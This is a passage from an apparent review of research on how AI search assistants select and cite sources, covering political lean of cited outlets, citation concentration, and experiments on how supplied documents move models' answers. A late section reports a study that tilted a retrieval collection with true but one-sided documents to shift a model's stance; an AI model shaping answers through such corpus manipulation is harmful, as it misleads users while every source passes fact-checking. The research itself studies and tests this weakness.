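Khan and colleagues also gave models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown its name, but in only 53% when shown its X handle. A respected outlet may therefore lose its advantage if the model doesn't recognise it.

A preference for certain names can also be sensible. In a test with research papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, and 19% when it was about computer vision. They treated the name as a sign of expertise in the subject. Their preferences for news outlets depended less on the subject, possibly because most outlets cover every subject. An assistant might then give a newspaper's economics and health desks the same weight, a weakness that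 outlet-level credibility ratings share.

In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to prove or disprove 12 political statements using ten named outlets, but gave them no articles. Four of the outlets were left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning. Most of the citations to these outlets went to the *Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and CNN. However, 25% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 62.5% of Claude's and 99.4% of Gemini's mentioned none of the ten, so Gemini's apparent lean rests on about a dozen answers. The researchers could find no similar real headline for 97% of the headlines that GPT-4o-mini supplied. The models were mostly inventing articles, so the test measures which outlets they name when they have no pages to cite. It is weak evidence about how an assistant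 chooses among retrieved pages.

### Cited but little used

In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the sources. *Answer Bubbles*, by Huang and colleagues, used 11,000 real queries to compare search tools that found their own pages. One was GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's search tool, which roughly approximates ChatGPT's search. About 40 of its 100 most-cited domains were also among Google Search's top 100, which gives the Jaccard score of a quarter mentioned earlier. Google's AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results shared about 81.

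Encyclopedias and other reference sites made up 27% of the domains that GPT-4o-mini cited, compared with about 10% for Google's overviews. Social media and forums made up 0.1%, compared with 8.5% for the overviews and 13.4% for ordinary Google results. The data don't show whether OpenAI's search left out social media and forums or returned them and the model didn't cite them.

To estimate how much the systems drew on the pages they cited, Huang and colleagues calculated source coverage for 1,100 queries per system. They divided every cited page into passages of roughly 100 words. For each statement in an answer, they gave the page the score of the passage most likely to support that statement. The page's source coverage was the average of those scores.

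Suppose an answer on the minimum wage cites three pages, with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the first page is 0.3 above it and the third is 0.3 below. If only the third page argues that the effect depends on local wages, the answer links to that argument but gives it little text. The researchers averaged these gaps over many answers to see which kinds of page the systems used more or less than the others they cited.

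| Type of page | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government sites | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Social media and forums | Too few to measure | −22.1 |
| Pages with a negative tone | −3.7 (may be chance) | −13.8 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |

Wikipedia's extra coverage added to its existing lead as the most-cited site in both systems. Perplexity, running a Grok model, favoured it even more, by 9.6 points. Forums had the largest shortfall, the 22 points mentioned earlier.

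The first page cited also scored higher than the others, by 12.8 points on Perplexity, 3.2 in Google's overviews and 1.5 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This doesn't prove that being cited first makes a page more influential, since a model may cite its most useful page first.

A page may score low because it was off topic or repeated what the other pages contained, so a low score doesn't mean that a system treated the page unfairly.

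### Long pages have more chances to match

The length effect is probably much smaller than it looks. Each page gets the score of its best passage, so a long page has more chances to match a statement by accident. If an unrelated passage has a 5% chance of seeming to support a statement, a page with 20 such passages has a 64% chance of a false match.

Huang and colleagues checked this on a smaller sample by averaging all of a page's passages instead of taking the best one. The shortfall for short pages in Google's overviews fell from 21.7 points to 1.1. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, a shortfall of 14.8 points became a surplus of 1.8. Averaging has the opposite fault, since it penalises a long report when only one passage supports the statement. The true effect of length is probably somewhere between the two results.

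This problem could also affect the other rows of the table. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short, so the best-passage rule may have exaggerated both the overuse of Wikipedia and the underuse of forums. The forum gap is large enough that some of it would probably remain after correcting for this, but 22 points is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Fewer "maybes"

Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers when it searched than when it didn't. Compared with the same no-search answers, these words were 60% rarer in Google's overviews but only about 12% rarer in Perplexity's answers, so search doesn't necessarily remove most of the hedging.

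Confident words such as "always" and "never" also became less common, by about 30% in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 50% in Google's overviews. Tentative words declined more, so the balance shifted towards confidence. The statement in the paper's abstract that confident language survived is therefore only partly true.

The comparison with Google also reflects differences other than search, because the overviews run on a Gemini model and use much shorter sentences. The GPT-4o-mini figure isolates the effect of search better, since the same model wrote both sets of answers. But most of the queries asked for facts, and with search a model can often look up an answer it would otherwise have had to guess. In those cases, dropping "perhaps" is an improvement.

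On a disputed question, the same change could hide uncertainty. If a review concludes that a higher minimum wage "may" reduce teenage employment and the answer states that it does, the answer cites the right source but overstates its conclusion. Huang and colleagues counted tentative words in the answers but didn't compare them with the hedges in the cited pages, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

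## Do cited sources lean politically, and how concentrated are they?

In the outlet-name experiments, models that had to choose between two equally relevant articles cited the left-leaning outlet slightly more often. Audits of working assistants find a much wider gap between left- and right-leaning sources. These audits count citations in finished answers, so the gap reflects every earlier stage as well as the model's own choices, and it is hard to tell what causes it.

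### Two kinds of leaning score

Researchers score an outlet's politics by its audience or by its content. An audience-based score depends on who reads or shares the outlet. In its simplest form it is

(R − D) / (R + D)

where R and D are the numbers of Republicans and Democrats who share the outlet's links. If 100 Republicans and 200 Democrats share them, the outlet scores −0.33, which is the edge of the left-leaning group in the Twitter-based scores that Yang uses.

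The main advantage is coverage. The Twitter dataset has scores for more than 129,000 domains, produced without anyone having to read the sites. But even sites with no political content get a score. Yang's data places both BioMed Central, a publisher of medical journals, and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, on the left.

A rater-based score comes from people who read the outlet and judge its political lean, such as the staff of Media Bias/Fact Check. It reflects what the outlet publishes more directly, but it depends on what the raters consider the political centre.

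The two kinds of score can disagree about the same outlet. Yang's scores put *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* in the centre. Dai and colleagues used AllSides pairs in which CNN Business was the left-leaning outlet. An assistant that cited only CNN could therefore look balanced in one audit and left-leaning in another.

### 33,000 links to news

Yang's data come from AI Search Arena, a website where people asked their own questions, compared answers from two models and could vote for the better one. They cover 24,069 conversations over seven weeks in spring 2025, with 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. News outlets received 32,865 citations, the 9% mentioned earlier. News made up 19% of citations from OpenAI's models, which cited fewer than two pages per answer, and 8% of citations from Perplexity's, which cited about nine.

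| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Perplexity | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares for Perplexity and Google the other way round, but the columns add up to about 100% only in this order.)

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias and notes that left-leaning and centre outlets together received over 98% of the citations. Most of those citations went to centre outlets, so the stronger evidence is the ratio of left to right, which was about 20 to 1 for Perplexity, 33 to 1 for Google and 48 to 1 for OpenAI. OpenAI had the smallest left-leaning share but the most lopsided ratio, so which provider leans most depends on the measure.

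The assistants rarely cited unreliable outlets. Lin and colleagues' combined quality ratings cover about 81% of the news citations. Among those rated citations, high-quality outlets received 96.2% of OpenAI's, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's.

Yang also used linear regression on 9,098 answers to English questions to check whether the questions could explain the gap. This method estimates how the left-leaning share changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. The baseline was 18.5% left-leaning and 2.5% right-leaning. The left-leaning share was about 4 points higher for Google's models than for Perplexity's, and about 3 points lower for OpenAI's. Whether a question was about the news made no significant difference, and Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems themselves.

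The regression supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because all the factors together explained only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share. Several numerical summaries of the question's meaning were also significantly related to that share, so what people asked mattered to some extent.

### Left-leaning outlets in Beijing and Moscow

Yang's scores put sina.com.cn, a Chinese news portal, and rbc.ru, a Russian business news site, on the left. The Americans who shared their links on Twitter may well have been mostly Democrats, but that is almost no evidence of how either site covers a dispute between American liberals and conservatives.

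These cases include some of the most cited outlets. Yang lists the 20 outlets that each provider cited most. In the lists for Google and Perplexity, the only American outlet in the left-leaning group is PBS, the public broadcaster. The others are Al Jazeera, *The Hindu*, Sina and RBC. In OpenAI's list, *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC received 3.9% of the news citations, more than a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning total.

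The regression shows the same pattern. The left-leaning share was about 10 percentage points higher for users in Russia and Mexico than for users in the United States, and 7.5 points higher for users in China, even though every question was in English. The most likely reason is that the assistants cited outlets from those countries. If so, some of the measured liberal bias comes from citing foreign news.

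It is hard to tell how much, because the top 20 lists cover less than a third of the news citations from Google and Perplexity. Rerunning the analysis on American outlets alone would help. The score may also err in the other direction, since Perplexity's left-leaning share would have been 3.3 points higher if the score had put *The New York Times* and CNN on the left, as some raters do.

### Compared with ordinary search

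Yang reviews several earlier audits which found that Google's search results and top stories also contained more left-leaning than right-leaning sources. A skew in an assistant's citations may therefore come from the search engine it uses.

Three audits tested assistants alongside a search product: *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026), and *The News with ChatGPT* (Jaidka and Furniturewala, 2025).

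| Audit | Queries | Systems | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936, mostly trending topics from July and August 2025 | Six assistants, Google and Bing | All eight lean left |
| Minici and colleagues | 24 news topics on seven days in May 2025 | GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Google News | GPT and Claude are to the right of Google News, Gemini slightly to its left |
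| *The News with ChatGPT* | Over 80,000 political queries in 11 countries | A custom chatbot with GPT-4o, and Google News | The chatbot leans slightly less to the left |

Zhang and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, where scores below zero are left of centre. The average and median scores were below zero for all eight systems. But only 2,281 of the queries (4%) came from a set of controversial questions, and Wikipedia received nearly a third of all citations to rated sites, so its rating alone could have moved every average.

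They also describe Grok as the least neutral assistant, because its sources' scores averaged exactly zero in only 16% of its answers. This is an odd test of neutrality, since an answer that cites two extreme outlets, at −10 and +10, passes, while an answer that cites one outlet with a score of 0.1 fails. Grok also gave no sources in 82% of its answers, so the 16% figure describes only a small part of them.

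Minici and colleagues asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each topic, such as the Gaza war or US tariffs. GPT-4o-Mini and Claude cited outlets further to the right than Google News did, but this doesn't mean their sources leaned right overall. All three models cited *The New York Times* and the *Guardian* less than Google News did, which may explain part of the shift.

The mix of outlets also did not change significantly when the researchers told the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing, or varied the reader's age, sex and wealth.

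Jaidka and Furniturewala tested a chatbot that took its articles from a news database, so their results can't show how ChatGPT's own search behaves. According to Yang's summary, the chatbot returned less relevant and lower-quality articles than Google News, and the quality gap was widest for queries about right-wing parties. The supplement to a later version of the study, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, has a heading that reads "Partisan bias is higher in Google News".

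On this evidence, assistants in general do not lean further left than ordinary search, and some may lean less far left. Google's models are the nearest to an exception. They had the highest left-leaning share in Yang's data and were slightly to the left of Google News in Minici and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues found that 6.4% of the domains Gemini cited scored below −5, which they class as far left.

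All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little newer evidence. The communications agency MHP Group (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 questions about local politics in the UK over seven days, and reported that the citations "lean centre-left". The agency published the result to promote its tool for tracking AI answers.

### Counting names instead of outlets

A different measure can give the opposite result. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) counted how often results named each party, politician or issue, regardless of the outlets' politics. The data come from the week before the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and the week before the US presidential election that November. The researchers sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" to four search engines from five European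 countries and 15 places in the United States. They also collected 205 answers from Microsoft Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not.

In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT named the radical right more than any other political family. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results were issues that surveys had found to matter more to Republican voters, such as immigration. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the share fell to 62%. Copilot's mix of issues was much like that of Bing, the search engine it uses.

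An audit of outlets could have found a left-leaning skew in the same pages. If a left-leaning newspaper publishes ten critical articles about a radical-right party, scoring by outlet gives ten citations for the left, while counting names gives ten mentions of the radical right. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mentions may be negative or come from left-leaning sources, but argue that visibility affects votes regardless of tone. Counting names also doesn't show a page's position, since a page can cover an issue Republicans care about without taking a Republican view of it.

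Damião and colleagues made their most useful contribution by comparing the share of mentions with three baselines: opinion polls, the previous election and coverage in popular news outlets. In Europe, Google's share of mentions for the radical right was 30 percentage points above the polls, 32 above the previous election result and 17 above the share in media coverage. ChatGPT's share was also above the polls and the previous result, but not above the share in media coverage, so whether it was biased depends on which baseline is right. The sample of ChatGPT answers was also small.

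### When is a skew a bias?

Yang's result also has no baseline for the pages that were available, so we can't tell from it whether Perplexity's citations simply reflect the mix of those pages. Suppose the web had 1,000 relevant articles on the questions people asked, with 240 from left-leaning outlets, 750 from the centre and 10 from the right. An assistant that picked among them at random would produce almost exactly Perplexity's figures. If the pool had 240 articles from the right instead of 10, the same figures would mean that nearly all the right-leaning articles had dropped out at some stage before citation.

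They also can't show at which stage the articles dropped out, as Yang acknowledges. But Zhang and colleagues found that when an assistant and a search engine used the same domain, it was most often the engine's first result, so ranking probably accounts for some of the pattern.

People who call the skew a bias have a good case. The left-to-right ratio was at least 20 to 1 at three companies, and no right-leaning outlet appears in any top 20 list, although Fox News is one of the most visited news sites in the United States. Foreign outlets inflate the left-leaning share, but they don't explain why the right-leaning share is so small. The outlet-name experiments also found a preference in the models themselves. A conservative reader who never sees a conservative outlet has the same reason to complain regardless of which stage removed it.

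One argument against worrying about the left lean is that most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and shares, where a source's politics hardly matter. Another is that expert raters rate left-leaning outlets as more reliable on average, so an assistant that chose only for reliability would lean left, but this argument depends on disputed ratings. Damião and colleagues add that raters class many widely trusted American outlets as left-leaning, which makes it hard to separate an algorithm's bias from the makeup of the news media.

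Assistants cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning news outlets in 2025, and so did the search engines that many of them rely on. This doesn't show that assistants discard conservative articles from a balanced set. To test that, researchers would need a record of the pages that each search returned for political questions, so that they could compare the political mix of those pages with the mix of the sources cited.

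### Measuring concentration

An assistant could be politically balanced and still depend on very few outlets. The usual measure of this is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It compares every outlet with every other:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, n is the number of outlets and x̄ is the average number of citations per outlet. A score of 0 means that every outlet received the same number, and a score near 1 means that a few received almost everything.

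Suppose an assistant cites four outlets 7, 1, 1 and 1 times. The average is 2.5. The first outlet differs from each of the other three by 6, and the others don't differ from one another. Counting each pair in both directions gives a total difference of 36. The denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5, or 80, so the index is 36/80 = 0.45.

One weakness of the index is that it leaves out outlets with no citations. An assistant that cites only two outlets, five times each, scores 0. If it also cites ten other outlets once each, it scores 0.33. Its citations then look more unequal, even though they cover six times as many outlets.

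| Yang's news citations | OpenAI | Perplexity | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,643 | 19,826 | 5,396 |
| Different outlets | 707 | 1,430 | 881 |
| Share of the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

This weakness explains why Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google in Yang's figures, even though its top 20 outlets have a smaller share of citations. Perplexity's models cited many outlets only once or twice, which raises the index. Google's models also had less room for large differences between outlets, because they averaged about six news citations per outlet, while Perplexity's averaged about 14.

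Citations from OpenAI's models were the most concentrated by both measures. Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, received 35% of the models' news citations. Zhang and colleagues found that a later ChatGPT model, GPT-5 Instant, also cited the two agencies more than Google and Bing did. The search engines gave more space to CNN, *USA Today* and the conservative opinion site Townhall. News agencies are a good source for what happened but publish relatively little argument about what it means, so an answer that relies on them may have few positions to report.

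### More concentrated than search?

The audits disagree on how concentrated the sources are. Minici and colleagues found fewer outlets in the models' answers than in Google News. GPT-4o-Mini returned 1,657 links from 127 domains, while Google News returned 1,677 links from 291. Per topic, Google News averaged about 20 outlets, Gemini 15, Claude 13 and GPT-4o-Mini 11, though the difference between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-Mini's links were significantly more concentrated than those in Google News, as measured by the Gini index.

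By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that all six assistants' sources were less concentrated than those of Google and Bing, as measured by the Gini index, although not every difference was statistically significant. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the assistants' answers.

The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Minici and colleagues asked for news and compared the models with a news product. Zhang and colleagues asked mostly about entertainment, people and sport, and counted every kind of website.

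Zhang and colleagues' result also describes all the answers together, while each user sees only one. The assistants cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer, compared with 7.3 on a page of search results. If a thousand people each got an answer from a different outlet, the Gini index would be 0, but each would have seen a single source. For someone asking about a disputed question, the number of sources in their own answer matters more than how evenly citations are spread across all answers.

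### Outlets with an OpenAI contract

Minici and colleagues also compiled a list of 68 outlets with publicly known OpenAI partnerships. GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher than Claude, Gemini and Google News did, and gave them a larger share of its links. This is better evidence than IPPR's finding about the *Guardian*, because the comparison with other systems partly accounts for the outlets' general popularity.

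It still doesn't prove that a contract makes a publisher more prominent. OpenAI's partners may just be more likely to allow its crawlers, and the *Guardian*, which is a partner, was one of the two newspapers that all the models cited less than Google News did.

Part of the apparent political preference in OpenAI's citations could come from its contracts with publishers. In Yang's data, *El País*, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde* together received 4.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, a third of the total for left-leaning outlets. OpenAI had signed agreements with all three titles or their owners in 2024.

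### Users' votes

Users of AI Search Arena voted on which answer was better, so Yang could test whether they cared about the sources. The test covered 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. It used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and sets the probability that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as length, number of citations and share of left-leaning outlets. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 0.2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 55%. The analysis finds the weights that best fit the votes.

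People preferred longer answers, and length was the only feature with a clear effect on their preference. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources had a statistically significant effect.

This result doesn't prove that users are indifferent, because only about one news citation in a hundred was to a right-leaning outlet, so the test had little chance of detecting a reaction to them. Most of the questions also weren't political. But the result fits the Pew finding that people rarely click on the sources in Google's summaries. If companies use votes like these to improve their assistants, the votes give them little reason to change the mix of outlets.

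### Council websites instead of local papers

Cited sources can also be concentrated in one country. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney collected 434 news summaries that Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. According to OUTinPerth's *AI technology may be stopping you from seeing the news you need*, only about a fifth linked to Australian media, and more than half of the most-used websites were American. The prompts came from Copilot's own suggestions and asked for things like the top global stories, so some preference for foreign outlets is unsurprising.

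Searchable, a company that helps clients appear in AI answers, ran a larger British test using local questions. It put 30,000 prompts through ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, asking 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* reported the results in October 2026. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among its 20 most-cited news sources.

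There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.9% figure. The same article reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%, and it doesn't explain how these figures fit with the first pair. The two pairs may be percentages of different totals. Searchable also sells visibility in AI answers, so it benefits if publishers worry about theirs.

The test gives a rare view of how ChatGPT searches before it selects sources. Press Gazette reports that ChatGPT split each question into several searches. A third of these targeted the council, the police or another official body, and one in seven targeted a local news provider. The preference for official sources therefore began with the queries, before ChatGPT had any results to choose from. On average the searches returned 12.3 websites, and the answer used four.

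Minici and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude, which cited government sites such as whitehouse.gov and cdc.gov more than Google News did. It also cited campaign groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union. But assistants do not always favour official sources. In MHP Group's test, about 80% of citations were to "earned media", a public relations term that mainly means press coverage. The test's questions were about politics, where there may be no official page to consult.

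For many local questions, the official page is a better source than a newspaper. A council's website has the date of a planning decision and the text of the application, which a newspaper can only copy. If the decision is controversial, the website usually gives the council's reasons, but the views of residents who opposed it are more likely to appear in the local paper.

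## Do different sources change the position an answer takes?

In the 2025 audits, assistants cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning news outlets. But the audits counted links, so they can't show whether the answers also leaned left. Outlets with different politics can support the same answer, as the CNN and Fox reports on the jobs figures did. To find out whether the choice of sources changes an answer's position, researchers have to change the sources and compare the answers.

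### The source-swap test

To test this, a researcher keeps the model and the question fixed and changes only the documents. For a question about the minimum wage, the researcher might supply five pages arguing that raising it eliminates jobs, then five arguing that it eliminates very few, then a mix of both, then no documents. The run without documents shows what the model writes from training alone. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researcher repeats each run several times and records which positions each answer mentions and which one it endorses.

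A simple way to measure endorsement is to score each answer +1 if it supports a proposition, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it does neither, then average the scores. If 50 of 100 answers support the proposition, 20 oppose it and 30 do neither, the average is +0.30. The effect of the sources is the difference between the averages with opposite sets of pages. However, a model that took a firm side on every question, half the time for and half against, would average 0, the same as a model that always explained both sides. To distinguish them, researchers also need to count the positions each answer mentions.

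A test of whether sources change an answer's position has to keep the question the same, because wording also has a large effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics. Replacing one side's terminology with the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the question's premise moved it by 1.14. The models also shifted towards the user's politics when a biography described the user as liberal or conservative, so the test should run without saved memories.

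### Fact-checking with and without sources

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models political claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or say they lacked enough information. Some models answered from training alone, some had a reasoning mode, and some could search the web. In a second round, every model also received summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim.

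The table gives the accuracy of selected models on 6,137 claims.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 85% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 61% | 84% |
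| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 92% |

Training alone helped little with this task. PolitiFact had labelled 1,931 of the claims "False", so a program that always answered "False" would have scored 31%. Only one of the nine standard models beat that, by less than a percentage point. The six labels make the test strict, because the line between "False" and "Mostly false" is a matter of judgement, and a model could choose the wrong label even when it correctly identified a claim as untrue.

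Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's accuracy, though the abstract describes the gains from search as moderate. Search didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

The summaries made the task much easier than ordinary fact-checking. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the right article for 98% of the claims, so a model mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its label. GPT-4o with search could often do something similar, because it linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason over it. Their results support the narrower conclusion that most models adopt the verdict of a relevant source. The study didn't test summaries with wrong verdicts, so it doesn't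 show whether the models would have rejected them.

The study also shows why a skew in cited outlets is hard to interpret. DeVerna and colleagues describe a strong liberal bias in the sources that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini cited. The most common source was PolitiFact, whose leaning score of about −0.3 would have counted as centre in Yang's audit. The skew remained when they left PolitiFact out. But these were also the models that search made more accurate, at least by PolitiFact's standard.

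### One question, opposite arguments

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) came closer to the source-swap test. They took 107 debates from ProCon.org, rewrote each question in neutral terms, and asked models to choose between two positions. They varied only the arguments in the model's input, giving it no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each. People had written the arguments, and none were aimed at language models. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues, and four others, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, answered questions on ten issues that had divided the first five.

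Claude 3.5 Haiku split 50–50 on whether to take down historic statues when it was given no arguments. It favoured removal in every run when it was given only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97% of runs when it was given only arguments against. When three out of four arguments favoured removal, 93% of its answers favoured it too. When three out of four opposed removal, 59% of its answers opposed it.

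Adding a single dissenting argument sometimes had a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when every argument was against it. When one argument in favour was added, only 6.7% of its answers were negative. The model may already have tended to support the law, so one supporting text was enough to restore that position. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved their answers by more than 50 percentage points. Omitting a view entirely from a small set of pages is therefore more serious, because a single page supporting that view could have reversed the answer.

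But some starting positions were very firm. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side before the model saw any arguments. All five models that took the full test had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not shift their answers. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after it saw arguments against one.

Sources could also lead a chatbot to take a side when it would otherwise refuse. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83% of runs when given no arguments. Across the issues, its refusals disappeared when the researchers supplied arguments, even when each side had the same number. An assistant that seems neutral without search might therefore take positions once it has pages to read, although the test pushed the model to choose by offering only two options.

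Triedman and Shmatikov give each model an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100, and the scores on the full test are only 5.2 to 7.1. These scores understate how much the models' answers change, because the formula counts a change only if a model's most common answer flips and gives the most weight to flips under balanced arguments. A model that kept its usual answer under balanced arguments but changed it whenever most of the arguments opposed it would score just 33.

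### True documents that all argue one way

The models in *MillStone* date from 2024 and 2025. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. (This Yang is not the author of the citation audit.) They asked 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, using a collection of about 52,000 documents. To tilt the collection, they added up to seven documents per topic, all supporting one side. A language model wrote these documents from real sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 additions and, after a review, judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims and argued clearly for the intended side.

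A retrieval system picked five documents for each question, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered from them. A separate model then scored each answer +1, 0 or −1.

| Added documents as a share of the debate documents on a topic | Score when they argue for | Score when they argue against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

With no documents added, the score was +0.04. At the highest share of added documents, supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points in one collection, and opposing answers led by 33 points in the other. The model and questions were the same, and the added documents contained no known falsehoods, so a fact-checker could have approved every source without noticing the shift in answers.

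The effect was large partly because the added documents ranked well. At the highest share, they made up about 19% of the debate documents on a topic but 35% of the five documents the model received on the "for" side and 28% on the "against" side. They may have matched the questions more closely than the older documents did because they were written for these debates.

Four other models shifted in the same directions. Between the two most heavily tilted collections, the score moved by 0.81 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.79 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and 0.41 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.70 for Claude.

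Yang and colleagues then used software to give the model two documents for, two against and one neutral where possible, along with an instruction to weigh both sides. Claude's scores in the two most tilted collections, originally +0.37 and −0.33, both moved to +0.02. The instruction alone, which couldn't supply any arguments missing from the original five documents, moved the scores only to +0.26 and −0.29.

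The same change also improved answers that had no overall lean. In the untilted collection, the average stance score barely moved, from +0.04 to +0.03, but GPT-5.4's rating of how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. The earlier answers had left out arguments even though their average stance was close to neutral. Because the instruction changed along with the documents, the documents may not explain all of the improvement.

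These figures probably overstate what would happen in a commercial assistant. Yang and colleagues told the models to use only the retrieved documents, to answer in three to five sentences and not to refuse for lack of evidence. An assistant with more room could describe the dispute and fill gaps from its training.

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) used 30 questions and five open models to test whether models agree with any text that pushes them, regardless of its content. Listing a few one-sentence arguments for "yes" before a direct question raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of "yes" answers from 10% to 43%. Models generally agreed less often when the arguments came from a different question, so the content mattered. Most negative or neutral opinions still didn't turn into agreement.

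### When training outweighs the page

Researchers have mostly used plain facts to study whether a model follows retrieved text or its training. They give the model a passage that contradicts something it learned, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and record which version it repeats.

Results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies that seem to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The number of passages also matters. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages, models relied on memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases.

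Newer models can still follow a plausible passage when they shouldn't. According to the same paper, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the supplied text plausibly contradicted that knowledge. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that in ClashEval, a 2024 test, models could abandon correct knowledge for incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time.

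Disputed facts seem to be an exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' answers were hardest to change on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance more strongly and consistently than how well known it was. This finding is hard to reconcile with the large shifts that Yang and colleagues measured on controversial questions, but they told the models to rely on the documents, which may explain the difference.

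The balance between supplied text and memory can be unstable even within one model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) on attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input a model draws on. Some heads relied more on the supplied text and others on memory, but they could switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

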